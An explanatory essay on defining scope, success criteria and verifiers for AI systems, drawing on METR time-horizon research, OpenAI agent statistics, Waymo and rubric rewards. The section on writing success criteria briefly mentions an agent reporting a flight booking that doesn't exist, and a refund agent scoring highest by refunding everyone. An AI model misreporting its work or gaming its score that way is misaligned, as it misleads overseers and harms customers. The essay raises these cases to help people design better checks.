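# Task scope and success criteria in AI system development

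## What it means to choose a target for an AI system

A target is what a development team decides its AI system should be able to do, such as find tumours in scans, play chess, answer customers' emails or write software. Teams usually choose a target before they collect data or pay for computing, and some targets are far harder to reach than others. How hard a task seems to people is a poor guide to how hard it will be for an AI system. For example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but no program at the time could hold an ordinary conversation about the match.

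A usable target has four parts. The task scope is the range of inputs, situations, actions and durations that the system has to handle. The success criterion is the rule for judging an attempt good or bad. An attempt, called a rollout in the technical literature, is one complete try at the task. The source of feedback covers both who or what applies the rule and how long this takes. Whatever applies the rule is called a verifier, and it can be a program, another model or a person. The limit on acceptable harm is how much damage from errors the team and the people affected will tolerate.

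"Write software" names a subject but leaves all four parts open. A team can start work on a target that specifies them: fix bugs that users report in one code library, count a fix as good if the library's tests pass, run the tests within ten minutes, and release nothing until a maintainer has approved it.

### Closed and open-ended tasks

Chess is about as closed as a task gets. The rules determine which positions can arise, which moves are legal and who has won. A program can play thousands of games against itself overnight and get a score as soon as each one ends, and losing a practice game harms nobody.

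A task is open-ended if its goal, methods or standard of success are not fixed in advance. "Run a research programme on battery chemistry" is an example. Nobody can list beforehand the situations that will come up. Success might mean a working battery, a much-cited paper or the discovery that a popular approach leads nowhere, and experts could disagree for years about which of these the programme had achieved. A bad choice of direction can use up a laboratory's budget before anyone recognises it as bad. Much ordinary office work has the same problem in a milder form. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workers are sometimes unsure what needs doing, goals shift during a project, and colleagues may not agree afterwards on whether the result was good.

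Large open-ended tasks contain smaller, much more closed pieces, and AI systems can do well on some of these long before anyone could hand them the whole task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents (models that use tools and take many steps without help) succeeded alone in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs, and in 25% at writing code for the software that serves its models to users. Across all research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate was 46% in October 2026. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

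### An example: refund requests

Most commercial targets lie somewhere between chess and a research programme. The example used throughout is an invented retailer that wants a system to decide customers' refund requests. All the figures are illustrative.

| Quantity | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Requests per month | 10,000 |
| Share from three simple types | 60% |
| Share from about 200 rare types | 40% |
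| Cost of a human decision | $5 |
| Cost of a system decision | $0.50 |
| Cost of a wrong decision | $80 |
| Time until an auditor can judge a decision | next day |
| Time until a disputed payment surfaces | 60 days |

The three simple types, which include parcels that never arrived and items returned unopened, account for 6,000 requests a month. The other 4,000 are spread over about 200 rare types, which average about 20 requests each.

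The scope here is the set of requests the retailer lets the system decide and what the system may do with them, which is to approve, refuse, or perhaps pass them to a person. A natural success criterion is agreement with the refund policy. Feedback comes from auditors and customers' banks, and the two can conflict, since a bank may reverse a decision two months after an auditor accepts it. Each decision the system makes saves $4.50 compared with a human decision, and a wrong one costs about as much as 18 decisions save. The retailer has to choose a limit on the harm from wrong decisions, because the table doesn't contain one.

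### Where the four parts enter training

Developers build most current systems of this kind in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a model processes an enormous body of text, often with code and images as well, and predicts each fragment from the ones before it. The model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the model assigns to the fragments that actually came next. This gives the model broad competence in grammar, facts, programming languages and even the usual form of a complaint about a late parcel. But pretraining does not particularly incline the model towards good refund decisions, because the text contains both good and bad decisions and the model learns to continue either.

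The second stage is reinforcement learning. Developers often precede it with a round of imitation, in which the model copies worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the team assembles tasks, the model attempts them, a verifier scores each attempt, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. If the scores come from an automatic check, such as a test suite or the known answer to a mathematics problem, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

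In one common version, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. Suppose the model attempts a refund request eight times and gets it right twice. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average is 0.25, so training makes the two above-average attempts more probable and the other six less probable. If all eight attempts are wrong, every score equals the average and the attempts don't change the model. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore depends on a model that already succeeds sometimes, and producing such a model is a large part of the purpose of pretraining.

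The quantity that this stage pushes upward is an average score:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

Here *θ* stands for the parameters, *D* for the collection of tasks, *x* for one task from it, *π* for the model's probabilities over possible attempts, *y* for one attempt, and *r* for the score.

*D* represents the scope of the target. If the retailer's training collection contains no requests about gift cards bought abroad, the system is never scored directly on them, and its decisions about them depend on what carries over from other requests. *r* represents the success criterion as the verifier applies it, which may differ from what the team intended. Feedback determines when *r* arrives and what it costs. The feedback delay is the time between the end of an attempt and its score, which for the retailer is one day or 60 days, depending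 on which signal it trains on.

The formula doesn't include the limit on harm. *J* is an average, and a plain right-or-wrong score counts every wrong decision equally, however much harm it does. A team that wants a limit has to add one, by subtracting a penalty for seriously harmful errors, preventing the system from taking certain actions, or sending some cases to a person after launch.

The formula also partly explains the recent pattern of progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, and notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. In the formula's terms, these are cases where *r* is disputed or arrives late.

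### The time horizon

Duration is one dimension of scope. A widely used measure of it is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these human hours indicate a task's difficulty, and not how long a system can run unattended, which is a common misreading. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

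In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. One of the long ones, making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. A program scores every task.

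Skilled professionals then attempted most of the tasks against the clock, over 800 attempts and 2,529 hours in all. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so that if one person needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. Kwa and colleagues chose this average because human times spread out by multiples, and it predicted the models' results better than the ordinary mean. Next, each model attempted each task about eight times, with every result reduced to success or failure. Finally they fitted a curve for each model:

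$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

In this curve, *t* is the time a human takes to complete the task, and *h* and *β* are fitted to the data. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

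The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. Extending the curve to 99% gives tasks of about 35 seconds. This extrapolation shouldn't be relied on, because METR doesn't have enough short, flawless tasks to measure reliability that high, but it does show that the tasks a model can do dependably can be far shorter than those it completes half the time.

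A single fitted curve also hides large differences in performance between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Difficulty also may not rise steadily with length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, so the step from three minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold.

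The time a task takes also depends on who does it. When METR gave outside contractors real issues from one of its own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. When METR describes a task as two hours long, it means two hours for a capable newcomer.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes much further, arguing that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the measure because the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and biased. I think that's too strong, at least for comparisons between models, since models' success rates fall fairly regularly as tasks take humans longer. But Witkin is right that the tasks are unlike most work, and Kwa and colleagues say so themselves. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same point using company data,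 including OpenAI's, and finds that horizons on real research work are much shorter than the benchmark suggests. Some of that gap may come from how human time is measured, if OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know the code. A team whose target is unlike METR's tasks shouldn't use the chart to predict its own prospects.

### Training, showing and deploying

A target for an AI system can be hard in three ways, which people confuse: it can be hard to train a system that does the task, to show that the system does it, or to deploy the system without unacceptable harm.

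How hard a task is to train for depends on whether there is relevant data, whether attempts sometimes succeed, and whether the score is worth optimising. None of these looks like a major obstacle for the retailer's three simple types.

Evidence of what AI systems can do can run out while the systems keep improving, as METR's own task suite shows. Version 1.1 had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Lee notes an estimate of 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained that could set an upper limit on its ability. METR now warns that measurements over 16 hours are unreliable on that suite, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,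 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results from an enlarged one.

The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that the system errs in fewer than 1% of cases. Auditors would need to check about 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, because a system with a 1% error rate would get through 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. The retailer receives that many requests in a day across all types, but an average rare type brings in only 20 a month, so collecting 300 takes 15 months. Even if the system handled that type very well from the first week, the retailer couldn't confirm it to this standard any sooner.

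A deployed system can face conditions that its test left out. According to Kwa and colleagues, very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, none involves other autonomous agents, and the environment typically changes only when the model acts on it. Refund requests differ in all three respects. Every wrong decision costs $80, and customers who learn which story gets a payment can reuse it and tell their friends, so the requests that arrive in March may differ from the ones the auditors sampled in January. Some of the resulting losses will appear only after 60 days.

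## How breadth makes a task harder, and how to narrow it

A task's scope can be broad in several ways at once. The retailer's system could accept requests in more languages, issue store credit as well as refunds, follow a dispute for weeks, or keep running after the refund policy changes. These extensions make the task harder in different ways, so a team has to know what makes a task broad before it can narrow it.

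### The dimensions of breadth

More varied inputs make a task harder. A system that reads typed requests in English has an easier task than one that also has to read handwritten receipts in nine languages and interpret photographs of damaged goods. Good results on typed English are only weak evidence of how well the system will handle photographs, so each new kind of input needs its own training examples and tests.

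Rare cases are a separate problem, which arises when a few kinds of input are common and many others hardly ever appear. A translation system can cover 20 languages without this problem if it has plenty of examples of each.

More tools and actions make a task harder because the choices multiply with each step. A system that picks one of 10 tools at each of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences, and with 20 tools it has 3.2 million. Most of these sequences are useless, and a few do damage, such as sending the same payment twice.

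Longer tasks give a system more chances to make mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step. Finally, the world changes after training. New products go on sale and customers change their behaviour, so a system that met its target in January may miss it in June even though nobody has altered it.

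Everyday office and household tasks combine most of these. ShellBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for personal assistants, gives an agent emails, calendars, spreadsheets, receipts, chats, outdated information and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, the agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school in 79.5% of cases. These models can easily read a calendar, but they did not reliably check it when the request was about something else.

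### Why rare cases dominate the later work

Suppose the refund system, deciding everything, gets 2% of the simple requests wrong and 15% of the rare ones (both figures are illustrative).

| | Requests per month | Error rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simple types | 6,000 | 2% | 120 |
| About 200 rare types | 4,000 | 15% | 600 |
| All requests | 10,000 | 7.2% | 720 |

The rare types account for 40% of the requests and 83% of the errors. If the team made the system perfect on the simple types, the overall error rate would fall only from 7.2% to 6%.

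The rest of the improvement has to come from the rare types, which are slow to work through. An average rare type accounts for 20 requests and three wrong decisions a month. Diagnosing the errors, collecting examples and testing a fix might take as long as it would for a simple type with 2,000 requests a month, but it removes only three errors out of 720. To halve the total, the team would have to fix 120 rare types completely, unless some share a cause.

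Random sampling makes this worse. If the team draws 1,000 past requests to train on, it gets about 200 of each simple type and about two of each rare type, assuming the three simple types are equally common. By chance, around 27 of the 200 rare types won't appear. Doubling the sample adds about 200 more examples of each simple type, which the system hardly needs, and about two more of each rare one. Early progress on a broad task is therefore a poor guide to when it will be finished, because the team meets the common cases first and each later gain takes more work than the one before.

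### How errors compound over a long task

If an attempt has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any single error ruins the attempt, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,n}$$

If each step of a 100-step attempt succeeds 99% of the time, the whole attempt succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, and reaching 99% overall requires 99.99% per step. An improvement per step that is too small to notice in a demonstration can therefore turn a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

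The formula assumes that errors are independent and can't be corrected. Real agents can reread their work and undo mistakes, and on long tasks this can matter as much as avoiding mistakes in the first place. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of those errors in time, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its success rate is back at 90%.

### Ord's half-life model

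The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of work the task would take a human. One rationale is that a longer task contains more steps, any of which could end the attempt. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance:

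$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}$$

Here *t* is the task's length in human working time and *T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, which plays the part of a half-life. A task twice as long as the horizon succeeds 25% of the time, and one three times as long 12.5%. To find the 80% horizon, set *S* to 0.8 and solve for *t*:

$$T_{80} = T_{50}\,\log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32\,T_{50}$$

Ord's model is easy to test because METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons. On METR's original task suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. METR researcher David Rein discusses this result in episode 47 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026). From that figure, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

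The next table compares Ord's curve with an S-shaped curve drawn through the model's two published horizons. The S-shaped curve is the kind that METR fits and that Kwa and colleagues used.

| Task length for a human | Constant failure rate | METR-style curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 24% | 39% |

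The AI model does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than Ord's half-life model predicts. A team relying on the half-life model would cut its tasks to an hour and a half and expect four in five to succeed, but the fitted curve predicts two in three.

Later analyses let the failure rate change with task length. They commonly use a Weibull curve, which raises the ratio *t*/*T*₅₀ to a power. A power of 1 gives Ord's model, and a power below 1 gives a failure rate that falls as tasks get longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Hamilton that found powers of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The two horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 imply a power of roughly 0.48. Ord has since withdrawn the constant-rate hypothesis and now thinks agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on.

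Zhao shows that the same curve can arise even if the agent's failure rate on each task stays constant, so the curve doesn't necessarily mean that an agent which survives the first hour is likely to survive the tenth. Suppose that half of all tasks, at every length, suit an agent badly and give it a half-life of 30 minutes, while the other half suit it well and give it a half-life of 20 hours. The average success rate falls to 50% for two-hour tasks, but only to 44% for four-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to drop sharply because, by the two-hour mark, the agent has already failed nearly all of the unsuitable tasks, and it still succeeds on most of the others.

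A curve based on one run per task isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but repeated runs help. If each task has a constant failure rate, the chance that two runs of it both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the failure rate declines during a task, two successes should be rarer than that. In METR's public data for five leading models, Zhao finds that two successes are more common, which counts against a decline. The result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, such as that runs of the same task are independent of each other. In METR's newer suite, it also depends on how METR obtained the human times.

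Other work on the same runs fits the idea that tasks differ greatly in how well they suit a model. Zhao reports a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The task therefore seems to affect the outcome much more than chance events during a run, and human working time captures only part of the difference between tasks. This gives a team narrowing its target a reason to consider the kind of task before its length.

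### Task length and kind of work at OpenAI

Benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work, so OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' use of coding agents are a useful comparison. The company published the latest set on 18 November 2026. OpenAI estimates how often agents completed a task without human intervention:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
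| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These numbers don't fit a constant failure rate either. Under Ord's model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks should become about 21% on the longer ones, but OpenAI's estimate is 35%. For March, Ord's model gives 5%, but OpenAI's estimate was 13%.

The kind of work matters more than its length. The following estimates cover August to mid-October. Two of them, on technical questions and on building environments, come from a Russian news report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

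| Kind of work | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the software that serves models to users | 25% |

For broader groups of tasks, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The best and worst kinds of work in the table differ by 54 percentage points, while the two bands of task length in October differ by 11. Task length may explain some of the larger gap, if monitoring jobs tend to be short. Even so, a manager could learn very little from a single success rate for "AI research" about whether to hand over a particular job.

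OpenAI described its method in a September report. An AI agent classified researchers' sessions as successes or failures, and OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. Both the classifications and the human time for each task were estimates. OpenAI also left out chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. In that report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated the method for November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the September and November figures don't form a single series.

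OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't separate the effect of better models from that of different tasks. This change could inflate the rise if researchers learned which jobs agents do well, or understate it if they became confident enough to hand over harder ones. If the November method still leaves out uncertain outcomes, it probably leaves out many of the tasks whose success is hardest to judge. OpenAI is also measuring its own product with records that outsiders can't inspect.

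Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, or tools that break, and Naam tried to correct for the resulting distortion. After that adjustment, Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long. The equivalent length for Google's agents, based on Google's own data, is about nine minutes.

### More requirements in each task

A task can also become broader by demanding more of a single attempt. In *FACET*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built about 6,000 tasks for agents that use the command line. They drew on a collection of more than 71,000 published "skills" (packaged instructions for particular jobs) and combined related ones into longer workflows with specific files, formats and constraints. A program then checks the result on an average of 22.77 points per task.

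Shi and colleagues tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on samples of their own tasks and of tasks from five other collections. Their own tasks average 22.77 checks each, and the model succeeded on the first try 27% of the time. It succeeded 80% of the time on Tmax, which averages 3.29 checks per task, and 83% of the time on Endless-Terminals, which averages 5.51. Compounding could account for a gap this large. If an attempt has to pass every check and the checks are independent, a 94.4% chance of passing each of 22.77 checks gives about a 27% chance of passing them all.

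The number of checks can't be the whole explanation, though. The success rate is 47% on Terminal-Lego, which has 16.60 checks per task, but 41% on Nemotron-Terminal, which has only 6.18. Tasks with more checks also tend to have longer instructions, more files and more steps that depend on one another, so comparing whole collections can't show how much difficulty each feature adds. Measuring that would require changing one feature of a task while keeping the others fixed.

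With three tries at each FACET task, the model's success rate rose only from 27% to 35%. If every try at every task had an independent 27% chance of success, the rate would have reached 61%. As in METR's data, the failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

### Ways to narrow a task

The most direct way to narrow a task is to restrict its inputs. The retailer can limit the system to three types of request, to orders from one country, or to purchases below a certain price. It helps if a simple rule can apply the restriction before a case reaches the AI system. For example, a database query can select "orders paid by card in the last 30 days", but identifying "straightforward complaints" requires a judgement that may be wrong.

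A team can also keep the system's environment constant, with the same software versions, request format and small set of tools. ShellBench tested models in different software environments, which determine what data and tools an agent can reach, and UA.News reports that one of Meta's models scored 56% in one environment and 38.1% in another. A developer who lets customers connect any tools they like has to make the system work with every resulting combination.

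Shortening the task reduces the opportunities for error. For instance, the retailer could have the system decide a request from the information already on file and leave any correspondence with the customer to staff. But shortening the task may help less than simple models predict, as in the case of Claude Opus 4.5.

It is often better to split a long task at points where something can check the work. If the 100-step attempt with 99% reliability per step is split into ten stages of ten steps, each stage succeeds about 90% of the time. If a check catches every failed stage and the system can redo each one once, overall success rises from 37% to 91%, for roughly a tenth more work. If the check catches only half of the failures, overall success rises to 58%. These calculations assume that a second try is independent of the first, which METR's and FACET's results suggest is often untrue. When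 an agent fails a stage because it doesn't know how to do it, a person or a different system has to take over.

The last method is to let the system decline. It estimates how likely its answer is to be right and passes the case on if the estimate is below a threshold. With a higher threshold, the system makes fewer errors on the cases it keeps, but it keeps fewer cases. This works only if the system tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Otherwise it declines cases at random, and its error rate doesn't improve.

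### Operational design domains and Waymo

Self-driving cars are the best-developed example of deliberate narrowing. In its standard J3016, the engineering standards body SAE International calls the scope of a driving system its "operational design domain". This is the set of conditions the makers designed the system to work in, such as particular areas, roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A Level 4 system in SAE's classification drives without needing a human to take over, but only inside its domain. A Level 5 system can drive on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

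A car can't decline a case as easily as a refund system can, so its task includes leaving the domain safely. If fog comes down during a journey, the passenger may be asleep or unable to drive. J3016 therefore requires a Level 4 system to bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition" by itself, for example by pulling over and stopping.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020 in the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide streets and little rain or snow. It opened to all riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles during 2024, and added Austin and Atlanta in 2025. It began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, after five years of carrying them on ordinary streets. In January 2026 it began a public service in Miami, which has much heavier rain than Phoenix.

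The order of this expansion is instructive. Waymo ran a complete service in a small domain and then extended it by city and by type of road. At each stage it could compare the new conditions with ones in which its cars already had a long record. Freeways have few pedestrians and no traffic lights, but a car there travels faster and has fewer safe places to stop. (The section on setting bounds on harm takes up Waymo's crash record.)

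Waymo's narrow domain also has drawbacks. People outside the service area get no benefit, and the company employs remote staff to advise cars in confusing situations. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first, and so many asked at once that replies were late and some cars stood still in traffic. Requests for help tend to arrive together, because a single event can confuse every car in a city. A team that plans its human support for an average day will have too few staff during such an event.

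### What narrowing would cost the retailer

If the refund system decides only the three simple types of request, its error rate drops from 7.2% to 2%, and its wrong decisions drop from 720 a month to 120. The model's capability hasn't changed. However, the system now decides only 60% of requests, and staff decide the other 4,000 a month.

The 2% figure also depends on the system always telling simple requests from rare ones. Suppose it mistakes 5% of the rare ones for simple ones. It then decides 200 requests a month that it should have passed on. At the 15% error rate, this raises the number of wrong decisions from 120 to 150. The real number would probably be higher, because the system would be applying the rules for lost parcels to requests about something else. Mistaking simple requests for rare ones does less damage, but it gives staff work that the system could have done.

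Handing requests to staff has drawbacks. The customer waits longer, and someone has to read the request from the beginning unless the system passes on a usable summary. The retailer's figure of $5 for a human decision is an average over all requests. Staff would no longer handle the easy ones, so the 4,000 that remain may well cost more than $5 each. When a courier strike or a faulty batch of kettles produces hundreds of unusual requests, they will all arrive in the same week.

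Like Waymo, the retailer can extend the system gradually beyond the first three types, beginning with the rare types that bring in the most requests or most resemble the ones it already handles. Testing limits how fast it can do this, because collecting the 300 decisions that auditors need takes 15 months for an average rare type. If the retailer pools ten related types, it can collect 300 in about six weeks. But the result would apply to the ten types together, and a good average could hide one type that the system nearly always gets wrong.

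## Turning a goal into a success criterion

To measure the refund system's error rates, an auditor must be able to tell a wrong decision from a right one, and "Follow the refund policy" isn't precise enough for that. Suppose a customer reports a missing parcel, the courier recorded that a neighbour took it in, and the policy doesn't mention neighbours. Auditors may disagree about whether an $80 refund is correct. Until the retailer settles such cases, neither its error rate nor any score it uses for training has a definite meaning.

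### A procedure for writing the criterion

The team starts by stating the goal as a result. The retailer's goal could be that every customer entitled to a refund gets the right amount once, and nobody else gets a refund.

Next, the team lists what would count as failure. The system could pay someone who isn't entitled, refuse someone who is, pay the wrong amount, pay twice, or tell a customer that money is on its way when it has sent none. The last failure is easy to miss if the team reads only what the system writes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, which records everything an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation, so the check should read the database.

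The team then chooses a check and tries it on attempts whose quality it already knows. At least one should be a reference solution, an attempt known to be right that must pass the check. The bad attempts should include near misses, each with a single fault from the list. If a capable model fails a task every time over many tries, Anthropic advises suspecting the task or the check before the model.

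The known cases also need a balance between those where the system should act and those where it shouldn't. Anthropic's guide includes a sample test for a refund agent. The agent passes if it verifies the customer's identity, processes a refund of no more than 100, sends a confirmation and resolves the ticket, and a model rates its manner as acceptable. This test works for a customer who is owed a refund, but if the retailer scored every request this way, the agent would get the highest score by giving everyone a refund.

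Finally, two experts score the same attempt separately. Anthropic's standard is that they should reach the same verdict. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), an essay on designing tasks for the command-line benchmark Terminal Bench, suggests a stricter version. Two experts each write a verifier from the task description alone, and any attempt that passes one verifier should also pass the other.

When experts disagree, the criterion is usually missing a rule. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) recommends settling each disputed case and writing the answer into the scoring guide, because adding raters only spreads the ambiguity. High agreement can also mislead. If two auditors each mark a random 2% of decisions as wrong, they will agree on about 96% of all decisions by chance. On a test set where half the decisions are wrong, two auditors who guess will agree only half the time, so high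 agreement there means much more.

### Kinds of check

| Kind of check | Cost per attempt | What it covers | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Almost nothing | The final answer only | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form, accepts lucky guesses |
| Software tests | Seconds or minutes of computing | The behaviour that the tests exercise | Miss untested faults, reject valid alternatives |
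| Formal proof | Little to check, often a lot to write | Every case within the formal statement | The statement may not express the goal |
| Simulator | Depends on the detail | Situations that the simulator models | The real world behaves differently |
| Rubric applied by a model | One or more model calls | Whatever the criteria describe | The model misjudges, or the criteria leave something out |
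| Human preference | Minutes or hours of paid time | Whatever the person notices | Favours length, confidence or style |
| Real-world outcome | Can be very high, including harm | The goal itself, or something close to it | Arrives late and mixes in luck and other causes |

A formal proof is the most reliable check in one respect, since a small program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before it. But the proof establishes only the statement that someone wrote down. If a developer requires a sorting program to return its items in order, but forgets to require that they be the same items it received, then a program that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet the requirement.

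Simulators work well for board games and some engineering problems. In medicine, nobody can build one accurate enough to show whether a proposed treatment would help patients, and testing an untrained model's proposals on real patients would be unethical.

Human preference can be used to judge almost any task, but people's choices are quite noisy. Developers often train a second model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its predictions as the score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to pick up on superficial features like length and formatting, and need many comparisons.

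Real-world outcomes are also a noisy measure of whether a decision was correct. A bank may side with a customer who lied about a missing parcel and reverse the payment, and the reversal then counts against a correct decision to refuse a refund.

A team can use several checks on one attempt. It can check the amount and the number of payments in the retailer's database, use a model to judge whether the message to the customer is clear, and have auditors examine a sample of decisions in full.

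### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, like a teacher's marking scheme. It allows reinforcement learning on questions that have many acceptable answers. In the simplest version, a judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share that it meets:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

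Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer, *k* the number of criteria and *w* the weight of each one. The value of *c* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. If the only criterion is "matches the known answer", the formula becomes an ordinary exact-answer check. Gunjal and colleagues therefore describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a special case of their method.

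One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall to avoid. In the fixed-weight version of the method, each essential criterion counts 1.0, each important one 0.7, the optional one 0.3 and the pitfall 0.9, for a total of 5.3. Because the points are added together, good arithmetic can partly make up for a dangerous dose. An answer that applies the formula to the patient's data correctly and then recommends all 780 at once earns at least 1.7 points, or 32%, and it earns 45% if the judge also gives credit for the working.

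Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10, so that the judge could weigh the criteria itself. This worked better than fixed weights. In one experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 other prompts.

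| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and the answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement came from having a reference answer, and turning that answer into explicit criteria added about four points. The test also scores answers with rubrics, which may favour models trained on rubrics. But in a separate experiment with science questions, training with rubrics beat training with plain ratings by up to 7% (relative) on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test scored without a rubric. Changing the details of the rubric had a modest effect. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria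 lowered it to 34.9%.

*ARES* (2026) found a smaller advantage for question-specific rubrics across seven benchmarks. Models trained with them averaged 52.69, compared with 51.79 for models trained with one general rubric and 49.53 for those trained on a judge's overall impression. Scoring answers by their similarity to a reference answer gave the best HealthBench result, 50.13, but the lowest average. This may be because many questions in the other benchmarks have good answers that don't resemble the reference.

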